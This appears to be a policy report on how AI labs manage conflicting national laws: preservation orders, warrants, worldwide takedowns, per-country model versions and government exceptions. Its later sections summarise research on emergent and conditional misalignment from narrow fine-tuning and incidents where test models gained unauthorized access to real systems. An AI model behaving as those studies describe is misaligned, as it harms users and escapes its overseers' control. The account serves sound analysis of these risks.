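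Separate supply chain rules from the same month allow China to investigate foreign companies that discriminate against Chinese buyers. Debevoise thinks the rules could cover a company that refuses a sale to comply with another country's export controls. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned firms seems even more open to investigation, because it is partly the company's own choice. Anthropic has little business in China to lose, but Google or Microsoft, which have suppliers and customers there, would have to take the threat more seriously.

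### The chats OpenAI could not delete

The 2025 order that suspended OpenAI's deletion of chats arose from a lawsuit the New York Times filed in December 2023 over the use of its articles. The Times and other news publishers worried that OpenAI was deleting chats that could serve as evidence, such as those in which ChatGPT had reproduced an article. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's order of May 13 covered even temporary chats and answers delivered through OpenAI's interface for developers, according to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025). It applied even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

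OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) recounts that she refused because she thought it was too early to judge whether the order was disproportionate or whether a sample of chats would be biased. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, in a June 3 filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), citing the privacy of "hundreds of millions of users around the world". Stein rejected the objection. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that he pointed to OpenAI's user agreement, which allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings.

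OpenAI now had a duty under American law to keep chats that European users normally have a right to have erased under the GDPR. The conflict was only partial, because the GDPR lets a company refuse erasure if it needs the data for legal claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* notes that even this strict law has exemptions for legal demands. The exemption would plausibly cover a limited sample of chats, but it is much harder to apply to every deleted chat in Europe, since a Danish user's questions about his divorce, for example, are not evidence in the New York Times's copyright case.

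No court ruled on that question, because the parties settled it. On October 9, Wang approved their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the general duty as of September 26. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving new chats from certain accounts linked to listed internet domains. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data, which dates from April to September 2025.

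The exception depends on where the request came from, so it covers an American on holiday in Rome but not an Italian student in Boston. OpenAI could apply it using location data, without checking anyone's citizenship. The exception came only after OpenAI had been keeping European chats under an American order for four and a half months. No European regulator is publicly known to have penalized the company for keeping them.

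The publishers could give up the European chats because American ones would serve nearly as well as evidence. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million anonymized chats, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. A prosecutor who wants one suspect's chats can't use other people's instead.

### A warrant for chats in Frankfurt

Suppose US prosecutors suspect a man in Hamburg of selling fake cancer drugs to Americans. They serve a California lab with a warrant for six months of his chats and give it 14 days to comply. The lab's Irish subsidiary stores the chats in Frankfurt, but staff in California can retrieve them. The lab has a worldwide turnover of $10 billion.

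In Europe, the maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so here it would be $400 million. A fine for one man's chats would almost certainly be a tiny fraction of that. Meta's record fine of €1.2 billion in 2023 was for years of routine transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States.

In the United States, the judge sets the fine for contempt. In 2023 a judge fined Twitter $50,000 for the first day it was late in obeying a warrant and doubled the amount each day. Twitter complied after three days and owed $350,000. If the fine had kept doubling, the total would have passed $400 million on day 13. At the flat $50,000 a day that each Chinese bank faced, reaching $400 million would take 8,000 days, or about 22 years. The lab can't tell in advance which kind of fine a judge will set, but a doubling fine makes a long refusal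 impossible for almost any company.

The lab's lawyers would probably take these steps:

1. Copy the man's chats the same day, so that routine deletion doesn't destroy them.
2. Check the account and dates in the warrant, ask prosecutors to drop anything they don't need, and find out whether a court has forbidden the lab to tell the man.
3. Look for a legal basis and a transfer ground under the GDPR. A certification under the 2023 adequacy decision may supply the transfer ground.
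4. Ask prosecutors to go through the mutual legal assistance treaty instead. This is slower, but European authorities would then collect the chats under their own law.
5. If the prosecutors refuse, ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant before the 14 days run out. Germany has no CLOUD Act agreement, so the lab would have to rely on the older comity cases.
6. If the judge refuses too, hand over only what the warrant requires, or accept a finding of contempt in order to appeal.

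The lab would probably lose in step 5. The chats come from Germany and the treaty offers another way to get them, but the request is specific, the evidence is important and the victims are American. The effort would still be worthwhile, because American judges and European regulators both consider good faith when they set penalties.

The outcome changes if the man or his chats are somewhere else.

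| The suspect | The chats | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| In Hamburg | In Frankfurt | No agreement applies |
| In London | In London | The agreement bars US orders that target people in Britain; under an ordinary warrant, the lab can use the CLOUD Act's right to object |
| In Manila | With a British subsidiary in London | A qualifying US order under the agreement removes British legal barriers |
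| In Shanghai | In Shanghai | Staff in China need Beijing's approval to hand over the chats |

The agreement removes the conflict only in the third case, though in the second it gives the lab a better chance of persuading a judge.

### When a court orders worldwide effect

A court can also create a conflict by telling a company what to show users in other countries. The two best-known cases concern Google's search results, and they had different outcomes.

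Equustek, a small Canadian maker of network equipment, sued a former distributor, Datalink, for selling products made with Equustek's trade secrets. Datalink left British Columbia and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from results on google.ca, but Datalink moved the goods to new pages. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove Datalink's websites from Google's results everywhere. Most of Datalink's buyers were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would have done little for Equustek. The judges added that Google had not shown that complying would violate any other country's law, and that it could return to court if it found such a conflict.

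Google then persuaded a federal court in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. In 2018, the Canadian court still refused to lift it. American law allowed Google to list Datalink's websites but didn't require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law.

The French data protection authority fined Google €100,000 for removing links under Europeans' "right to be forgotten" only from the European versions of its search engine. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't require Google to remove such links worldwide. Google had to remove them for searches throughout the EU and seriously discourage people there from finding them through other versions. Many countries don't recognize this right or strike a different balance between privacy and the public's access to information. The court still left national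 authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing both interests. Nine days later, it held in another case that EU law doesn't stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a defamatory post worldwide.

An Australian judge took the local approach in 2024, when the online safety regulator wanted X to hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users worldwide. X had already blocked it in Australia. The judge refused to extend the order, partly because it would have let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see.

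Courts are more likely to issue a worldwide order when a local one would leave most of the harm in place and no other state requires what the order forbids. They are more likely to accept a local remedy when countries disagree about the underlying right and the company can block users by location. If a chatbot gave out Equustek's trade secrets, a judge would have good reason to order a filter for every user, since a competitor in Texas could use the secrets as easily as one in Vancouver. If the chatbot repeated a Frenchman's old conviction, a filter for users in the EU would probably be enough. The lab would want to offer such a filter before the judge considered ordering the lab to retrain the model.

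## When do labs keep one set of rules, and when do they make separate ones?

Courts rarely order a company to apply one country's rule worldwide, but companies often choose to do so because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) describes how EU rules spread this way without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. A company that must meet EU standards to sell in Europe often finds it easier to meet them everywhere.

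### Why companies follow one country's rules everywhere

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gives five conditions for the Brussels effect. The state needs a consumer market too large to abandon, institutions able to write and enforce detailed rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules also have to cover something that can't easily move away. Chatbot users meet this condition better than investors do, because few people would emigrate to use a different chatbot, while investors can move their money abroad. Finally, the company must find it difficult or unprofitable to divide its product by market. Bradford thinks this last condition best explains why some companies follow one rule everywhere while others take advantage of laxer countries.

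A product can be hard to divide by country for several reasons. Two companies can't merge in the United States and stay separate in Europe, so a merger has to satisfy the strictest authority. A company may also be technically unable to separate its data systems by country. Or it may be able to make two versions of a product, but lose the savings of producing one at scale. A lab can easily divide its contract terms by offering each customer a different contract, but it has much more trouble dividing a model's weights.

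In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied the theory to AI while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. They expected a company's decision on whether to split its product to depend largely on how early in development the split would have to happen. If a law limits the data a model may learn from, a lab has to train a second model and pay much of the development cost again. If a law only requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, the lab can add a sentence to the screen for users in that country. Tesla made a late split when it used a software update to reduce the functions of its driver assistance system in Europe but not elsewhere.

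Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market, enough to keep most large companies there. They tentatively predicted that companies would follow parts of the AI Act outside Europe. For general-purpose models, they thought this would depend partly on whether compliance required changing a model's original training.

The final Act covers general-purpose models, and its duty to test for systemic risks seems especially hard to confine to Europe. When a lab tests a set of weights for the European Commission, it also tests the weights it uses in Brazil, so extending the duty to the rest of the world takes almost no extra work. Notices that an image came from an AI model are easier to confine, since a lab can switch them off outside Europe with little effort.

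Even the GDPR, one of the best-known examples, had only a partial effect. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that only 58% of popular websites gave Americans, whom the law didn't protect, both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere.

Chinese rules have had much less influence of this sort. Many companies already make separate products for China. Bradford adds that technology companies don't adopt China's stricter speech rules elsewhere because they don't want customers to associate them with the values behind those rules.

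### Comparing the costs

Siegmann and Anderljung compare a company's profits outside the strict market under each choice. Let *R*₁ be the revenue the strict version would bring in there, and *V*₁ the running cost of following the strict rule there. Let *R*₂ and *V*₂ be the same amounts for a looser version, and let *F* be the cost of having a second version at all. A single strict version is more profitable if

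*R*₁ − *V*₁ > *R*₂ − *V*₂ − *F*

or, after moving the terms around,

(*R*₂ − *R*₁) + (*V*₁ − *V*₂) < *F*

The left side, *L*, is the lost sales and extra running costs from applying the strictest rule everywhere. The right side is the cost of a fork, which includes building and testing a second version, documenting it for other regulators, and checking which version each customer should get.

Running costs matter most when a rule requires human labor. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 estimate that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. If a country required human review of every flagged chat, a lab that applied the rule worldwide would have to hire enough reviewers to cover its users in every country.

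The lab can also leave the strict market. Let *M* be what it would earn there after paying to comply. Compared with leaving, the lab gains *M* − *L* from a single strict version and *M* − *F* from a fork. It should therefore keep one version if *L* is the smallest of the three amounts, make a fork if *F* is, and leave if *M* is.

Suppose a country requires chatbots to refuse questions about doses of prescription drugs. A separate set of rules for that country would cost the lab $40 million a year: $10 million to build it, $20 million for extra testing when new models come out, and $10 million to check where users are. The other amounts depend on the market.

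| Situation | Earned in the country (*M*) | Loss from one strict version (*L*) | Cost of a fork (*F*) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few users elsewhere ask about doses | $60 million | $25 million | $40 million | One strict version, for a gain of $35 million |
| Many nurses elsewhere rely on the answers | $60 million | $90 million | $40 million | Fork, for a gain of $20 million |
| Many nurses elsewhere rely on the answers, and the country is smaller | $30 million | $90 million | $40 million | Leave |

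The best choice can change as more countries regulate. Suppose five countries, each worth $60 million to the lab, forbid different lists of drug questions, and applying any one list worldwide would cost $50 million. If only one country had a list, the lab would make a separate version for that country for $40 million. With five, it might pay $40 million for the first version and $20 million for each of the others, since it could reuse its location checks and testing tools, for a total of $120 million. If the lists overlap so much that one filter covering all five would cost only $100 million worldwide, the single filter is cheaper. If the five countries had the same law, one separate version could serve them all, so labs have reason to ask governments for identical rules even when they dislike the rules.

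Reputation affects these numbers too. Nestlé has drawn criticism for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries than in rich ones. Siegmann and Anderljung think AI companies are especially vulnerable to complaints about double standards, because the press is eager to criticize them and their own employees protest. Such complaints add to the cost of a fork. Some customers may also see compliance with a strict law as a sign of quality. If enough of them do, *L* falls below zero and the lab earns more by applying the law everywhere.

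### When a government wants fewer safeguards

Siegmann and Anderljung assume for simplicity that a product that meets the EU's rules also meets everyone else's. This works when countries differ only in how much they forbid, but not when a government demands that a lab remove a safeguard, because the strictest version of the product would not satisfy that government.

Suppose a government offers the lab $200 million a year for a model that helps its police track people's movements without their consent, which the lab's usage policy forbids, and threatens to ban the lab if it refuses. Dropping the prohibition for everyone would satisfy this government but could break privacy laws elsewhere and lose customers. Making separate rules for that country looks far better, since it would cost $40 million a year and leave a gain of $160 million. But this calculation omits the harm to the people the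 police track, who aren't the lab's customers.

The fork may also be legal, and if no other state forbids the lab to supply it, the only obstacle is the lab's own policy. In Bradford's theory, a rich market leads companies to adopt its stricter rules elsewhere, but a rich customer that wants looser rules gives a lab a reason to relax them, at least for that customer.

### Exceptions in government contracts

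Labs can probably make separate rules most easily through a contract. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for government customers, and it gave the Pentagon separate Claude Gov models under a looser policy that kept the two disputed prohibitions. No law required these exceptions; Anthropic agreed to them in negotiations with a large customer.

Other parts of the same government got less leeway. The ordinary usage policy still applies under the terms Carahsoft has offered federal buyers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing Semafor, reports that the prohibition on surveillance had caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

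Bargaining power may explain part of this difference, since the Pentagon's contract was so large. Anthropic's principles probably also explain some of it. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to analyze foreign intelligence but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, so it was at least consistent in resisting domestic surveillance.

The lab can apply a contract exception without checking anyone's location, because it knows who signed the contract. The remaining restrictions can be much harder to enforce if the lab can't see what the customer types, as on the Pentagon's own systems.

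### Models tuned for one country

A lab can adapt a model to a country without retraining it from scratch. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI does this with additional training on the finished model, because full retraining would cost too much. In Siegmann and Anderljung's terms, this is a fairly late fork, and the expensive part of the work is shared across all countries.

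OpenAI published its limits on such versions on February 6, 2026. They build on its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company intends its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), some "red-line principles" apply to every deployment, including those for governments. For example, the company will not allow its models to enable mass surveillance or persecution, or let anyone use them for large-scale manipulation.

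OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. A local version may use a different language or tone, but it must not change the substance or balance of the facts. If the law makes OpenAI leave something out, OpenAI has to tell the user in the answer itself what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

A user who saw such a notice would at least know the answer was incomplete. A strict censor might object to the notice too, because it draws attention to the forbidden subject.

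OpenAI's pilot in Estonia, which adapted ChatGPT for students to local curricula and teaching methods, is an easy case because an Estonian history syllabus doesn't conflict with any other country's law. OpenAI presents this kind of work as a response to governments that want AI suited to their needs, so customer demand seems to have driven it more than any legal order.

The version planned for the United Arab Emirates is harder to reconcile with one global policy. Albergotti reported on the same day that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a ChatGPT tuned for the country's dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him it was for the government's use. One anonymous person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line, but that doesn't show that OpenAI agreed.

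The public in the UAE would continue to use the global ChatGPT, changed only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. The country would therefore have two versions, because a government customer had asked for a separate one.

OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts clearly covers the public version. It may not cover a version for civil servants, because OpenAI made the promise for products it provides directly to consumers. A politically slanted assistant for officials might therefore be compatible with the published text. The red line against large-scale manipulation would be a stronger objection if the government put the same assistant on a website for citizens.

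As far as is publicly known, the tuned version has not been released. In November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI covering government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. The emirate also began a pilot in which AI helps check food imports while officials make the final decisions. An official said the partnership began in early 2026, according to Essaid (2026) in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*. Work like this doesn't obviously need a model with different political views. The partnership OpenAI announced with Chile on November 17 also has practical aims, such as building civil servants' skills and helping startups develop AI applications.

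### Filters that depend on the user's location

In January 2026 the social network X split the rules for Grok, xAI's chatbot, in two. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The nonprofit AI Forensics analyzed more than 20,000 images made with Grok and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire" and about 2% appeared to show minors. X first limited image editing to paying users, but according to TechSpot, this only stopped free users from requesting edits in public replies. They could still edit images on the website and in the app.

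Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and California announced one on January 14. Later that day, X published new rules (quoted in Kapoor 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. It would also refuse to generate new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

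X did not explain why it treated the two functions differently. Editing was at the center of the scandal, and still allowing it in some countries would have kept the scandal going, so X had a strong reason to stop it everywhere. X blocked image generation only where the law required it, which kept the feature available in other countries and took little technical work. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected such location checks to be cheap, because regulators would probably accept a good-faith check of a user's internet address.

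The legal work costs more, because X has to know where these images are illegal and change the filter when a law changes. TechSpot lists Britain among the places where the block applied in January. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026, so X had to consider whether its existing limits were enough for 27 more countries. If enough governments pass such laws, X may find it simpler to block these images everywhere.

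X also seems to have spent too little on enforcement. The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change images with Grok. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. The second finding is weaker evidence against the filter, since X could have blocked new images without deleting old ones.

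Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could hardly test one version properly, let alone one for each group of countries. Separate versions look cheap to a company that doesn't pay to test them. Vergnolle also found that X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it has published under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission was investigating Grok under that law and had not reached a decision by December 3. A large fine would raise the cost of neglecting such tests.

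### Customers that a lab turns away

Labs sometimes withdraw service without a government order. Anthropic cited no legal duty when it barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025. It changed only its access rules, and everyone else kept the same models and usage policy. By contrast, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026 because the Commerce Department had left it no workable alternative, and Apple withdrew its encrypted backups from Britain after a secret government notice.

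TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) says that the decision could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions, and describes it as the first time a major American AI company had formally excluded customers because of foreign ownership. If Anthropic had considered only the revenue from these customers, it would probably have kept them, because they already used the same product as everyone else and didn't need a separate version.

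Anthropic also worried that excluded firms could build applications for hostile military and intelligence services, or use Claude's answers to train competing models. A separate version with stronger filters would not have prevented that training, because people can train models on harmless answers as well as dangerous ones. The risk from competing models is partly commercial, so the company was protecting its own business as well as the public.

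Checking internet addresses is not enough to enforce this exclusion, and indirect ownership is especially hard to judge. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a Luxembourg holding company that owns 60% of a German car parts maker. Multiplying the two percentages gives the group only a 36% share of the German company, but the group can still control both companies, and Anthropic's rule covers control as well as majority ownership. To apply the rule consistently, Anthropic would have to trace who owns its business customers and check again whenever someone sells a stake.

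## Do separate rules make models less safe?

Separate versions of a model will probably do little harm if they differ only in what they say about politics, but the harm could be very large if one has weaker safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons. Researchers have tested some of the risks in experiments, and labs have disclosed several leaks. But no published study compares the safety records of labs with one policy and labs with many, so part of the case against separate versions rests on inference.

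### Testing every version

Labs describe their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers two configurations of the same weights. Fable 5.1 has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. Anthropic notes throughout which configuration it tested. It used Mythos 5.1 to measure what the underlying model can do and Fable 5.1 to measure what ordinary users get.

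This approach works well when versions differ only in their filters. If Anthropic has tested whether Mythos 5.1 deceives people or sabotages its work, it has little reason to repeat the test on Fable 5.1, because the same weights produce the answers. The filters still need their own tests, and so do the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Safety instructions of this kind improved how the model handled harmful requests on Anthropic's website. A lab that replaced those instructions in one country would have to retest the model there.

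One set of tests can also serve several governments. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice, so meeting both doesn't double the work.

A version with different weights saves much less. The system card's table of contents lists no section on a government version. Anthropic announced the Claude Gov models in June 2025 and wrote that they had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. But it published no alignment results for the main Claude Gov model in use in February 2026 until its risk report that month. That model was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had lightly retrained to refuse less often in classified settings. For its assessment, which it called lightweight, Anthropic relied largely on its earlier tests of Sonnet 4.5 and added one automated audit, in which another model tries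 to provoke bad behavior.

The audit found that Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, in some cases including tasks that Anthropic had not meant to make it less likely to refuse. Measures of deception and sabotage barely changed. The results are fairly reassuring about the risk of the model turning against its users, but less so about the risk of users misusing it.

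Anthropic has a strict rule for reusing old audit results, because small amounts of extra training can change a model's behavior significantly. A retrained model for wide use needs at least part of the audit again, unless the retraining used less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and there is no reason to expect a relevant difference. A lab with twenty retrained national versions could therefore need twenty audits for every new model. A lab in a hurry would probably skimp on auditing the versions that earn the least, though this is an inference.

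### Can training for one exception change other behavior?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. A model trained on secure code did not do this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

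The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A large model continued "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but wrote about tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

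GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The low overall rate therefore offers little reassurance to a lab whose best models are probably at least that large.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned to write insecure code long before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven training runs that led to this wider misbehavior, stopping early enough would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. For GPT-4o, which the researchers couldn't inspect partway through training, a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss of skill.

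*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct remedy. Blocking one pattern of internal activity throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same pattern to an untouched model produced misaligned answers, which is good evidence that the pattern helps cause them.

However, a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a collection of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other dish was safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

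The researchers got a larger effect by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions if told to format its answers like code. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. In another test, they gave models up to 10,000 examples of good behavior after the insecure code, but prompts that resembled code could still bring out the misalignment.

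This is the closest experiment to an exception for one country. If a lab trained its global model to drop certain refusals whenever a prompt came from a particular ministry, tests that never mentioned the ministry could miss any harm the training did. But this comparison is an inference. A ministry would be asking for fewer refusals, not poisoned recipes, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial.

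The purpose of the training also seems to matter. Betley's team found no misalignment in models trained to write insecure code for users who had openly asked for it for teaching. An exception that a government customer requests is more like this than like secret sabotage. But Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training when the test questions included cues from the teaching examples.

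Anthropic's audits of two of its own low-refusal models are limited evidence, but they also point to a milder effect. Lowering refusals seems to affect other behavior, though much less dramatically than training on hidden harm does. Besides Claude Gov, the company tested a version of Claude Opus that it trains to refuse almost nothing and uses mainly for safety research. This version rarely refused even when instructed to, and when it graded other models' behavior, it was much more tolerant of their cooperation with harmful requests. Measures of deception and self-preservation rose modestly but stayed within the range of other recent Claude models.

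A lab can't yet predict how far a given exception will spread. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous acts. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, so a single safety score could hide a change that matters in one country. They also note that measured rates depend on the questions, the grading model and the cutoffs, and that researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs.

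None of this applies to a fork that changes only a contract or a filter, because such a fork involves no training.

### Leaks from less restricted versions

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited number of companies access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model from information hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

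Anthropic disclosed a longer failure in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undetected.

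This case is directly relevant to forks, even though no government was involved. Anthropic had one filter policy with one exception, which it applied to the wrong people for eleven months. Each additional version gives a lab another setting to get wrong. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspects that people who get past such filters may often go around them rather than trick them. If so, a lab that strengthens its main filter while adding exceptions gains less than it might hope.

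A less restricted version can also do damage without being leaked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The company had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment connected the models to the internet.

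A lab would have less restricted models even if it refused every government request. Anthropic trains a low-refusal version of each production model for its own safety tests. A thief who stole the ordinary weights could probably remove the refusals, since Lawfare reports research showing that people can do this quickly with open-weight models. A government version therefore adds little to the danger from stolen weights. It adds more to the danger from stolen or misused access, because someone who can only send questions to a model can't retrain it to remove its safeguards. The danger grows with the number of people and places that can reach the less restricted version.

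### Changes that outsiders may not see

A lab under a secret order might be unable to tell its outside testers about a version it made for one government. The British rules on technical capability notices, for example, would forbid the lab to reveal the notice. Its published system card could then describe the global model accurately but omit the government's version.

Anthropic acknowledges that testing before release may miss hidden behavior in a model, especially where the lab sees little of how customers use it.

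No government is publicly known to have secretly made a lab change how a model answers, so this risk is an inference from the secrecy rules. The risk also exists without forks, since a government could order a hidden change to a lab's only version, and that change would reach users everywhere. A secret fork would reach fewer people, which limits the harm but also leaves fewer people able to notice it.

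### Where users go when a model disappears

A lab that withdraws from a country may push its users toward models with weaker safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries worried about losing American models keep open-weight models in reserve. Their advice gives governments a reason to prepare for a switch, but it isn't evidence that users switched when Fable 5 went offline in June, and no published figures seem to show whether they did.

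The risk depends on what the alternatives can do. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the strongest, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the findings. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. In another, they had to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

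| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that the model used to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It scored 32% on the browser test, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The simulated network was easier than a real one because nobody was defending it and the testers gave the model its initial access.

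The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore compares abilities, and an ordinary user with bad intentions might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request.

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights (TechInformed), so it can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own machines. GLM-5.2 has a similar weakness. CAISI (2026) found that its safeguards had mixed performance and let it help develop cyberattacks.

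Users who switch don't have to give up much. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Outside testers also know less about the alternatives. According to Just Security, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from UK AISI, which had published many on American systems.

Still, a withdrawal probably doesn't change much for serious attackers. Fable 5's filters were designed to block them, so they already had reason to use open-weight models. Most users who lose a model are programmers or office workers, and many would turn first to an older Claude model or another American lab. More users would move to models with weaker safeguards if every American lab left a country at once. Defenders might then be hurt most, because they would lose the best tools for finding flaws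 in their own systems while attackers kept the tools they already use.

### What a fork can protect

Separate rules can keep one country's bad law from affecting users elsewhere. If a lab makes a separate version for China, a user in Lyon can still learn about the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989.

Local law may also demand more protection than the lab's global rules do. For example, a lab could apply China's ban on virtual partners for minors only in China at first, and see how well it worked before extending it to other countries.

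A mistake in a single global policy also affects every country. An attacker who finds a hole in a global filter can use it anywhere, and a filter that is too strict blocks legitimate work everywhere. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's filters to go on blocking some harmless requests. A separate setting made the failure on the contractor platforms possible, but it also kept the failure from affecting ordinary customers, whose filters stayed on.

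### Permitted speech and catastrophic misuse

Most of these advantages concern what a model may say. If one country bans jokes about its king, the ban affects almost nobody outside that country. Some speech rules, such as a ban on discussing a disease outbreak, do more damage, but the harm usually falls mainly on people in the country that made the rule.

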